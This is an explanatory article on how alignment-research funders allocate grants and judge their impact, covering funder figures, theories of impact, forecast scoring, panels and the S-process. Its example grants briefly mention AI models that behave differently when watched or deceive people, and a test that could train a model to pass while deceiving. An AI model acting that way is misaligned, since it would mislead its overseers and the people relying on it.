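# How funders evaluate the impact of alignment research grants

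## What funders want to find out, and why it is hard

Alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems reliably act as people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour (UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, press release, February 2026). AI companies do a good deal of this research. Outside the companies, foundations, individual donors and governments fund it through grants, and many of them want to know what their money achieved.

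### Who pays, and how they choose

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its specialist grantmakers investigate proposals or look for people to write them. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the lead investigator, according to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The same post puts its combined funding for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. Funding for technical AI safety, which includes alignment research, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

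For years the best-known fund for small grants was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their hours on research or running organisations. According to EA Funds, the group of donor funds it belonged to, the LTFF has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it. One of them explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many other funders had entered the field, that the managers had other valuable things to do, and that unusual grants, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, created legal risk for the charity behind the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money goes to existing applicants and similar projects. About $0.9 million goes to starting a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time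 head, takes applications at any time and expects to make grants mostly below $150,000.

Other funders bring in evaluators for each grant round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), long financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, engages part-time recommenders. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. Lightcone Commons, a platform that launched in July 2026, adapts the SFF's method for many funders. Evaluators rank projects, each funder chooses which evaluators to follow, and funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their giving in that round.

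Regranting gives chosen individuals a budget to give away using their own judgement. On the platform Manifund, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's fundraising post *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026).

Governments mostly run open competitions. The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, with money from other governments, foundations and AI companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Expert panels choose among applications, and the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The February press release promised a second round in the summer, but the institute's page *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely. In the United States, two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which offers university teams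 about $1.5 million each for a year.

Most of the table's figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which describes many of them as best guesses. The figures are current as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Who chooses | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Staff | $351M | Over $1B expected |
| OpenAI Foundation | Staff | None | $250M estimated; no grant list published |
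| Longview Philanthropy | Staff advising large donors | About $60M | $200M, from a target since taken down |
| Macroscopic | Staff | $30M | Up to $100M, all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Staff | No figure | About $100M planned |
| SFF | Part-time recommenders | $34M | $63M, main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | Part-time evaluators | Not yet open | About $45M, first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Founder | About $15M | $40M expected |
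| Schmidt Sciences | Staff, through calls for proposals | $10M | $20M estimated |
| BlueDot Impact | Staff | Almost nothing | About $9M so far |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Staff | Not yet open | About $10M a year estimated |
| Manifund | Regrantors and individual donors | $6M | $7M so far |
| LTFF | Part-time managers | $1.2M | Closed in August |
| Transformative AI Fund | Full-time staff | Not yet open | About $0.9M in seed money |
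| Alignment Project | Expert panels | Launched | Over £27M awarded |

Adding up a column would give a misleading total. Some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot and BlueDot then makes grants. Most rows also combine alignment research with policy work, training or security.

### The terms, with one invented grant

Suppose a fund gives a researcher $120,000 for a year to build a test of whether a language model behaves differently when it has clues that someone is watching.

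The *output* is what the grant directly produces, in this case the test and a paper describing it. An *outcome* is a change in what other people do because of the output, such as an AI company starting to run the test before each release. *Impact* is the difference the grant makes to the final goal, which here is a lower risk of harm from advanced AI. For instance, the company might hold back a dangerous model that it would otherwise have released.

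Impact depends on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened had the fund not made the grant. Suppose the grant paid for a test, and a university group was six months away from publishing an equally good one. The grant then made such a test available six months earlier. That lowers risk only if the test catches something during those six months or someone builds on it sooner.

An *ex ante* judgement uses only what the fund knew when it made the grant, while an *ex post* judgement also uses everything learned since, including the news about the university group.

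### Four questions inside "did it work?"

Did the grantee do the work? A short report and a link to the finished test will usually settle this.

Judging whether the work was good is harder, because someone competent has to run the test and try to break it. The test may turn out to pick up odd wording in the prompts and have nothing to do with being watched. A reviewer who only checks that the paper exists will miss this flaw.

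Funders also want to find out whether the work changed anything. The grantee may not know. Engineers at the companies that might have used the test do know, but even they can only guess what they would have used instead.

Finally, funders want to know whether the decision was right, given what was known at the time. Suppose the fund put the chance of any company adopting the test at one in five. Non-adoption was then the most likely result, so it is weak evidence of a mistake. The fund would need to look at a batch of such grants to tell whether one in five was a sensible estimate. Similarly, a project can happen to succeed even if the decision to fund it was careless.

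It is easy to confuse how a grant turned out with whether the decision to make it was sound. In 2017 Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit. Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts that the company professed a strong focus on safety at the time. Under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving staff member, one commenter called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". That is a judgment of the outcome. Whether the decision was wrong in 2017 depends on what the funder could have known about OpenAI's course and what it expected to gain from the grant. Someone who thinks the result was bad can still find the decision defensible, and would need separate evidence to conclude that it was not.

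### What the answer is for

Funders put evaluations to three uses, and each needs different evidence.

The most frequent decision is whether to renew a researcher's grant for another year. The fund has to decide within weeks, so it relies on whether the work got done and whether it was any good. Outsiders should be careful about inferring the fund's opinion of the work from the result. The Coefficient Giving recruitment post listed several reasons why a grantee that the organisation rates highly might still be short of money. The grantee may want a wider mix of funders, or may have become able to expand only after its last grant. The extra spending may be useful but fall below Coefficient's bar, or nobody may have had time to review the renewal.

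To improve its later choices, a fund has to review grants that failed as well as those that succeeded, and what it predicted for each. This can show, for example, whether it favours tests over theory too much. Some funders also use judgements of past grants to decide who gives out money next. Manifund describes raising the budgets of regrantors who make good grants, and Lightcone Commons keeps records of evaluators' recommendations so that funders can decide how far to trust them. In this arrangement, misjudging a grant makes the record wrong and also misdirects future money.

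A third use is accounting to donors, and the closure of the LTFF shows that a track record can stop being useful when a fund's team changes. The managers retired the fund's name because they thought its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, which a new team could not inherit. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, similarly decided in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it could not rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the new Transformative AI Fund and asks donors to judge it by those. The first is due before the end of 2026, but at the start of November Manifund could not find any of the fund's grants in public. For now, donors have no record for the fund that is taking applications, only a long one for the LTFF, which has stopped taking them.

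### Five difficulties

**The final goal cannot be observed in time.** Suppose the company runs the invented test for years and never releases a dangerous model. The test may have prevented it, or there may never have been anything to prevent. If a disaster does come, the fund learns something, but too late to use it. So funders track substitutes. Coefficient Giving presents its rising dollar totals as a "proxy" for finding promising opportunities, while saying that moving money is not the goal. Those totals measure the funder's own activity rather than the output of its grants. Lightcone Commons says that very few reliable proxies separate good grants from bad ones, and that even fewer are hard to game.

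**Effects can take years to appear.** In 2019 Coefficient Giving granted $250,000 to a side project to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety, run by students connected with a Stanford group on existential risk. The first cohort had five fellows, and the project had no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, a research training programme that now takes cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A review after one year would have found few results. Coefficient Giving uses the example to show that early bets compound. It does show that they can, but it was chosen from among the successes, so it doesn't show how many equally modest projects failed. The delay is a particular problem in this field because Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. If it does, the results of a grant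 made today may come too late for the decisions they were supposed to inform.

**Other funders might have paid.** The research organisation FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, and its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, lists five principal supporters. If one had declined, the other four might have covered the gap, or FAR.AI might have done less. If each of the five claims all of FAR.AI's work as its own impact, the same work is counted five times. Timing also matters. Manifund is less excited about its regrantors' $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, because the money came after $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the SFF. Funders also respond to one another. Lightcone Commons points out that each has a reason to wait for the others to pay first, because it then has more money left for things that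 only it cares about.

**A few grants, usually called *hits*, account for most of the value.** In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors put $143,000 into Timaeus, a new research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation that received $160 million in Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund treats the early money as if it had bought shares, and calculates that the stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of its whole regranting programme to date. This measure deserves some suspicion, because the amount a bigger funder later chose to pay is evidence that well-informed people came to rate the group highly, but not that Timaeus has lowered any risk. Still, if value is anywhere near this concentrated, a review of ten randomly chosen grants will probably miss the one that matters, and the verdict on a whole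 fund can depend on a single grant.

**Experts disagree even on whether a result helps or harms.** An alignment grant can do harm as well as waste money. A test for deception, for example, might help a company catch a deceptive model, or it might help the company train a model that passes the test and deceives people anyway. Experts have the same dispute, on a much larger scale, about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Such disputes also affect ordinary grant decisions. Manifund reports that in 2026 the organisation that runs the SFF's rounds asked a panel of nine outside bodies for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. That number is not small compared with the 115 grants in that year's main round, but it doesn't measure how much alignment research is contested, because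 the SFF also funds advocacy.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked informed readers in *Open Thread 456* to put weights on about 80 AI safety accomplishments, and then to predict his own weights in a second survey. Everyone in the second survey is estimating the same thing, so differences between their answers come largely from the difficulty of turning opinions into numbers or from not knowing his views. A fund can average out noise by adding reviewers, but this won't remove real differences in worldview.

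## Stating before the grant what success would look like

If a fund waits until a grant has ended to decide what counts as success, it will tend to settle on whatever the grantee produced. Several funders therefore ask about success on the application form. *Grant applications and grand narratives*, a 2023 essay by someone who had applied to the LTFF, Lightspeed Grants and the SFF, describes their questions. The LTFF and Lightspeed Grants asked what the project's goal was, how applicants would know they had reached it, and what the path to impact was. The SFF asked for the organisation's plan for "improving humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing".

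A full statement of what success would look like is a *theory of impact*, the chain of steps by which the grant is supposed to lead to the final goal. Most guides call it a theory of change.

### Writing a theory of impact

The usual advice, as in the EA Forum's *Theory of change*, is to work backwards from the final goal, asking what would have to happen just before each step, until the chain reaches something the grantee can produce. People who start from the research tend to plan only as far as the paper. Effective Thesis' *Theory of Change for High Impact Research* calls this a common failure, in which the researcher assumes that impact will "magically happen afterward".

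Each step needs to name who must act. "Companies adopt the method" doesn't specify whether the actor is an engineer with two weeks to spare or a manager who can delay a release. The EA Forum guide also warns against combining two achievements in one step, such as a government that "introduces and enforces" a regulation.

The writer then says how likely each step is and what an observer would see if it failed. Oxford's Agile Initiative, in *Our approach to Theory of change in research*, has researchers list the assumptions behind the chain and base a risk assessment on them. It also tells them to check with the intended users that the planned output will be usable. For an alignment grant, that check may take one email to a safety engineer.

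Aird's *Building a theory of change for your research* quotes a passage from Charity Entrepreneurship that says this matters more for a charity than a business plan does for a company. A company with a bad idea soon runs out of money, while an ineffective charity can carry on for years.

### An invented interpretability grant

Suppose a fund is considering a $150,000 grant for two researchers to spend 2027 on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. They want to build a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags wrong answers the model gives despite having the correct information. The final goal is for fewer deceptive models to reach the public.

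| Step, working back from the goal | Who must act | What the fund would see if it failed | Chance, if the steps below succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company holds back a deceptive model it would otherwise have released | Managers who approve releases | An alarm, then a release anyway | 1 in 20 |
| A company runs the detector before a release | Its safety engineers | Safety reports that mention only other tests | 1 in 4 |
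| Outsiders confirm that the detector works on other models | Independent researchers | No follow-up, or papers reporting that it fails | 2 in 3 |
| The detector catches false answers it has not met before | The two grantees | Results no better than asking the model whether it lied | 6 in 10 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in order gives a 60% chance of a working detector, a 40% chance that outsiders also confirm it works, a 10% chance that a company also uses it, and a 0.5% chance that it also stops a release. This calculation leaves out other routes, such as a company adopting the detector without waiting for outsiders. Whether the detector would stop a release is also nearly impossible to check, because a detector that never raises an alarm may have had nothing to catch.

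So the fund writes its predictions about the steps below that one:

1. By 31 December 2027, the grantees will release a paper and code that a reviewer can run (90%).
2. By the same date, the detector will catch at least 80% of the false answers in a test set the grantees have not seen, with false alarms on at most 5% of the true ones (60%).
3. By 30 June 2028, a group with no ties to the grantees will publish results confirming that it works on another model (40%).
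4. By 31 December 2028, an AI company will state in a published safety report that it ran the detector before a release (10%).

Each prediction has a date and a way to settle it, because without them it may be impossible to check later. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to be checked for accuracy. A prediction such as "The work will influence the field" would also be too imprecise.

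### Scoring the predictions

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability given to prediction i, and yᵢ is 1 if it came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

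If the first two predictions come true and the last two do not, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.01. The score is then 0.34 ÷ 4 = 0.085, which looks excellent.

If a company does use the detector, the last gap becomes 0.9² = 0.81 and the score rises to 0.285, worse than saying 50% every time. The fund would have a poor score because of a grant it was delighted with. This will often happen to a fund that looks for hits, because a hit is usually something the fund thought unlikely. If such things happen 10% of the time, saying 10% is still the best policy over hundreds of predictions, but the score over four predictions is mostly luck.

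With enough predictions, a fund can also check its *calibration*. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is not much use, because a fund whose predictions come true half the time could assign 50% to every one and be perfectly calibrated without learning which grants are more promising. Its forecasts would have no *resolution*, meaning that the probabilities wouldn't separate the things that happen from the things that don't. The Brier score rewards both calibration and resolution.

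### Open Philanthropy's record

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its page *Internal Forecasts*. Staff investigating a grant could fill in a table of predictions in their internal write-up and usually scored them when the grant came up for renewal.

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions as of March 2022, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. The predictions covered all the organisation's causes, including farm animal welfare and global health, so the results are not specific to alignment research. The percentages below come from his published counts.

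| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| Over 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| Over 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| Over 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| Over 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| Over 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| Over 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| Over 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| Over 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

Calibration was good except for the highest-probability predictions. The last row has only eight predictions, but three of them missed. If such predictions really came true 95% of the time, three or more misses out of eight would happen less than 1% of the time. A reader on the EA Forum argued that the errors at both ends pointed to general overconfidence. In response, Prieto fitted a line through the ten groups and found some support for this. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1, and his 95% interval for the slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1.

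The overall Brier score was 0.217, only a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Prieto's slides *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022) split the score into 0.004 for miscalibration, minus 0.037 for resolution, plus 0.250 for how uncertain the events were to begin with. The low miscalibration means that the probabilities staff gave were close to how often the events happened. But resolution could have been as high as 0.25, so staff were not very good at telling which events would happen. One explanation is that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, though Prieto was unsure whether more effort would be worth the time. The slides also report that accuracy did not seem to improve over the years.

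The predictions without a result may matter as much as those with one. Staff had a true or false answer for 55% of the 1,345 predictions that had come due. Another 487 were overdue, mostly because staff were waiting for a possible renewal. Staff had marked 115 as "not assessed", for reasons including vague wording, the effort of checking, a condition that never arose and a grant that never happened. A further 57 had no end date, so they could never come out false. Influence on other people's work is harder to word precisely than a hire or a publication, so results are probably missing more often for the outcomes that funders care about most.

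Staff usually both wrote and scored their own predictions, so they could choose easy questions or give themselves the benefit of the doubt without noticing. Long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones, and Prieto suspected that staff were avoiding hard long-range questions. Only 2% of the predictions were about bad outcomes, too few to test conclusively whether staff leaned towards optimism. Open Philanthropy was experimenting with having other people suggest the questions, but outsiders lacked context, much of which was confidential.

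Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures. In March 2026 it closed its Forecasting Fund, which paid for other people's forecasting work, but its own grantmakers still often make predictions about grants, according to the fund's page. The closest later study is from GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly in global health. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) examined 660 GiveWell forecasts made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results. Staff somewhat overestimated the chances of events they thought likely and somewhat underestimated the chances of those they thought unlikely, much as at Open Philanthropy. GiveWell could not settle some forecasts on time because they concerned its own planned analyses, which it had not finished. Both GiveWell and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines, a bias that could also affect the dates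 set for research grants.

### When the aim is to find out whether an idea works

Some grants pay for a first look at an idea that may well be wrong. A result that rules the idea out can be a success, because it saves the fund and others from spending more on it. But such a result can be hard to distinguish from a project that merely failed. "We could not build a detector" may mean that the approach is hopeless, the code had a bug, or the money ran out.

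For an exploratory version of the invented grant, the fund might write:

> By 31 December 2027, the grantees will test the detector on three models they have trained to give known false answers. They will first show that it works on a simple case where we already know the right result. If the detector beats asking the model directly on at least two of the three models, we will consider a larger grant. Otherwise, we will stop funding this approach.

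The simple case guards against bugs, and the comparison with a direct question sets a baseline the detector has to beat. The last two sentences matter most. If the fund would renew the grant whatever the test showed, the result won't inform its own decisions, though it may still help others.

Suppose the fund would put $2 million into such detectors without a test, and thinks there is a 50% chance that they are a dead end. A test that reliably exposed dead ends would cost $150,000 and save the fund an average of $1 million in grants. Real tests are sometimes wrong, so the saving would be smaller.

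Funders do make some grants partly to learn whether an approach works. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says in *Our grantmaking process* that its team was the first to fund Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety, partly to learn whether the format could have an impact when other funders were sceptical. It now considers this one of its better grants. It is harder to find a published case where the approach did not work and the funder could show that it had learned something.

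A loose criterion for success can leave a funder unsure how to judge a grant afterwards. In 2022–23, the LTFF gave $71,000 for six months of work on how US regulation of prediction markets might improve. Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated the grant, still considered it a good one given what was known at the time, but was "a bit confused" about how happy to be with it afterwards (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The fund's published reasons listed a written report as the product, but no finding that would have led the fund to continue or stop.

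Success is even harder to define in advance for theoretical work. The same report describes a $100,000 grant for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research on alignment. Oliver Habryka, the manager responsible, guessed that its main effect would be to expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, but he did not particularly trust his own specific predictions. A fund in that position can at least state who will judge the work and when, even if the judgment is subjective. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave a 75% chance that an expert it trusted would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years.

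### Milestones and changes of direction

Researchers can't promise a discovery, so milestones tend to cover the foreseeable parts of the work, such as hiring someone or publishing a paper. In Prieto's slides, the sample predictions for a research institute are that it will hire at least two postdocs, publish at least three papers on one subject and run a workshop. All three could come true without anyone using the research.

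In the hypothetical grant, the prediction that the grantees will release a paper and code is the easiest to tie to payment but the least informative for the fund. If the next payment depends on the release, the grantees have a reason to publish a weak detector in December, even when they would do better to find out why it is weak.

Good researchers also change their plans. Suppose that in April the grantees discover that their detector responds to the model's uncertainty and has little to do with falsehood. They drop it and spend the rest of the year studying what they found. All four of the fund's predictions turn out false, for a Brier score of 0.335. The fund forecast badly, but the grantees may have been right to change their plans.

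The fund should keep the old predictions and score them, because deleting them would make its record look better than it is. It can judge the grantees on a dated note that explains what they found, why they changed course and what they now expect.

### Whether to fix the criteria in advance

Prieto reproduces his colleague Luke Muehlhauser's list of reasons for stating expectations before a grant. Muehlhauser points out that people easily forget what they expected, and that "seems likely" might mean 55% or 90%. Where nobody can measure a grant's impact, checking predictions at least gives staff some feedback.

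The LTFF's $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold, a site for play-money prediction markets, illustrates why funders need to write down their reasons. In notes from March 2022, Zhang justified the grant as an investment in three engineers and their team, not a bet on prediction markets. By June 2023, Zhang could report that the team was performing at or moderately above expectations, although the grant's total value had become less clear. A reviewer without the notes might instead have judged the grant on whether play-money markets had made the future better.

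Asking applicants what success would look like can tempt them to exaggerate. *Grant applications and grand narratives* describes an urge, when seeking funding for a narrow project such as testing vegans for nutritional deficiencies, to make things up and to claim more certainty and impact than the evidence supported. The essay acknowledges that funders are looking for very large successes, so dropping the question would not remove the incentive to exaggerate. But an application form can make clear that a modest, well-understood goal is acceptable. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says it prefers a clear theory of impact but will fund work without one if the case is otherwise good enough.

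A more serious objection is that the funder's own theory may be wrong. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of Alexander Turner's alignment research, yet recommended $220,000 for another year of it and thought the grants to Turner were probably among the LTFF's best in recent years. Turner's approach, which Habryka had thought would be fruitless, had produced more insight than he expected. If Habryka had required a theory of change that he found convincing, he would probably have turned Turner down. A grantmaker's opinion of his own grants is not strong evidence that they did any good, but this case does show how a strict rule can exclude the work most likely to change a funder's mind. Coefficient Giving, which says it has no single theory of change for AI, warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

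Much of this objection applies to conditions on a grant, not to predictions about it. A prediction in the funder's files records what the funder expected and leaves the grantee free to do something better. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Open Philanthropy's staff typically scored their predictions while investigating a renewal, so a grantee who had sensibly changed plans could be asking for more money from someone who had just marked several predictions false.

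## Expert panels that choose among proposals

When a fund receives hundreds of applications, it often asks a panel of experts to score how promising they are. The panel members read a plan and a list of earlier work before any of the proposed research exists, so a high score is a forecast rather than evidence that a project had any impact.

### The Alignment Project's first round

The UK AI Security Institute opened the first round of the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. Its *Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage process.

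By 10 September, applicants had to submit an expression of interest. They had 500 words to describe the problem and how they would solve it, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. They also listed their five most relevant earlier outputs. The institute assessed each submission by asking five questions:

- Is it relevant? The problem should be well defined and fit the project's research priorities.
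- Is it feasible? The plan should be realistic for the time and money requested.
- Is it innovative? The work should go beyond small improvements to what exists.
- Is it actionable? The research should have tangible outputs and a route by which other people will use them.
- Can the team deliver? Its members should have the skills and track record, and the budget should be reasonable.

According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), an application had to pass on all five questions, so great originality could not make up for an unrealistic plan. Only the question about action comes close to covering impact, and a plausible route is enough to satisfy it.

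The institute's Research Sponsors, experts who would later advise the applicants, judged the quality of the eligible submissions. Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to work with an assigned sponsor on a full application. The sponsor could suggest a narrower question, criticise the methods, point out risks and help match the budget to the work.

A separate panel assessed the full applications. The institute kept sponsors off it to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has spent a month improving a proposal may well want it to win. A Selection Board then made the decisions. Each funder in the coalition, which included AI companies, could also score applications by its own criteria. The guidance doesn't explain how the board would combine those scores with the panel's.

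The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026. The winners came from eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology.

Most rejections came at the first stage. At most one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, but about six in ten of those won a grant. The sponsors, whom the institute kept off the final panel, had therefore already decided most cases, using about 1,200 words per application. The timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the first results, although sponsors could have started on early submissions sooner. They had not yet worked with any of the applicants on their proposals, which removes the particular bias the institute was worried about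 but doesn't make a quick reading more accurate.

The recommended project length of four to six months also favored teams that could start immediately, although the institute considered longer projects case by case. The institute would not normally pay for training.

The UK AI Security Institute gave rejected applicants no individual feedback but told them they could revise and apply in a future round. By August 2026, no similar programme was likely that year, and the institute was directing readers to its other academic grants.

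### Other ways to divide the work

The AI Security Institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants paid for research on protecting society and critical infrastructure from AI-related risks, a wider subject than alignment. Two UK public research funders ran the assessment. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes how more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then assessed those, and the institute chose 20 for grants of up to £200,000.

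An early panel for this field met in late June 2015 to choose among proposals for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, was offering about $6 million of the $10 million it had received from Elon Musk. Nearly 300 applicants competed in two rounds, and 37 projects won funding. Some were funded because Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after concluding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

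| Programme | Applications | Shortlist | Grants | Who made the first cut | Who made the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, round one | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | Research Sponsors | Selection Board, after an independent panel |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Over 300 | 82 | 20 | Over 150 external reviewers | The institute, after an expert panel |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Nearly 300 | No figure | 37 | Expert reviewers | Review panel |

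The two British programmes each funded at most about 7% to 8% of applicants, but they made their steepest cuts at different stages. In the Systemic grants, about a quarter of applicants reached the shortlist and about a quarter of those won, so the panel and the institute did much more of the choosing than in the Alignment Project.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) is unusually frank about what went wrong, although Future of Life Institute staff reviewed it before publication. Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's decisions. But the organisers, following advice from first-round reviewers, had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out before the final panel could score them, and Open Philanthropy thought the pressure to keep budgets small might have contributed. It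 also thought this might partly explain why few winning projects dealt with deep learning, the technique behind today's language models.

Open Philanthropy also read the first-round proposals itself and found significantly fewer very strong ones than it had expected from the organisers' poll of their reviewers. It planned to track publications and conference presentations but did not expect to know with confidence how well the projects were succeeding.

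The US National Science Foundation used its ordinary review process for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it launched in 2023 with some money from Open Philanthropy. A panel of outside researchers judges each proposal on its intellectual merit and its broader benefit to society. The panel only advises the programme officer, who recommends the awards and may pass over a well-rated proposal because several others cover the same topic.

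### The S-process

A panel usually accepts or rejects a proposal with a set budget. The Alignment Project told applicants that the size of their request would not affect their chances if they justified it. The SFF instead asks its recommenders how much each project should get. In its *S-process*, a recommender states how valuable the first dollar to a project would be and how that value falls as the project receives more. Software then uses these valuations to propose grants.

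In a simplified example with invented projects, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $150,000 to allocate in blocks of $50,000. They have assigned a value to each project's first, second and third block.

| Project | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | 10, 8, 4 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Theory group | 3, 2, 1 | 9, 7, 5 |
| Benchmark | 7, 5, 2 | 6, 3, 1 |

They take turns, and each block goes wherever that recommender thinks it would do most good, given what everyone has allocated so far:

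1. Ana funds the tool (10).
2. Ben funds the theory group (9).
3. Ana gives the tool a second block, which she values at 8, ahead of the benchmark's first at 7.
4. Ben gives the theory group a second block (7).
5. Ana funds the benchmark (7), because a third block for the tool is worth only 4 to her.
6. Ben gives the theory group a third block (5). He valued the benchmark's first block at 6, but Ana has now paid for that, and he values the second at only 3.

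The theory group ends up with $150,000, the tool with $100,000 and the benchmark with $50,000.

Suppose an ordinary panel averaged the two opinions of each project's first block. The tool would score 8, the benchmark 6.5 and the theory group 6. If the panel funded the top two, it would reject the theory group, which gets the most money under the S-process. One enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded there. That suits a fund looking for hits, since experts often disagree about unusual ideas, but it also means that one person's mistake can be expensive.

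Only the order of each person's own scores matters in this example. If Ben doubled all his scores, nothing would change, so a generous scorer has no more influence than a harsh one.

Recommenders can still gain by misstating their views. Suppose Ana guesses that Ben will pay for the benchmark, and claims to value its first block at 3. On her third turn the software gives another block to the tool, and on Ben's last turn it gives his money to the benchmark. The benchmark is funded as Ana wanted, and the tool gets an extra $50,000 that would otherwise have gone to the theory group. If she is wrong about Ben, the benchmark may get nothing.

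In the real process, funders see the recommenders' evaluations and decide how much of their money to allocate according to each one, so they have to assess the recommenders as well as the projects.

### Do reviewers agree?

Most of the evidence about panels comes from other sciences, especially biomedicine. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They collected 43 reviewers' scores and written critiques of 25 applications and found no agreement about the applications' quality. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

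Discussion can bring the members of a panel into agreement while different panels still disagree. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when reviewers agree no more than they would by chance. Individual reviewers scored 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between different panels was −0.05. A fund with a single panel would see its members agree, but not that a different panel would have reached a different view.

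Part of the trouble was that reviewers differed in how they converted a given number of weaknesses into a score. Each reviewer was consistent, however, as Hamilton (2018) reported in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*.

The study may have found no agreement because of the applications it used. All 25 had eventually won NIH funding, so they were probably more alike than a normal batch. A later experiment was a fairer test because half of its 48 NIH proposals had failed to win funding. Each of 412 scientists reviewed three of them, and agreement was still low.

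Reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. The study used a hypothetical funding cut-off that the reviewers did not know.

The largest recent study covers several fields. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed data from 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review, it was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps, by an amount that a standard formula predicts:

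Reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

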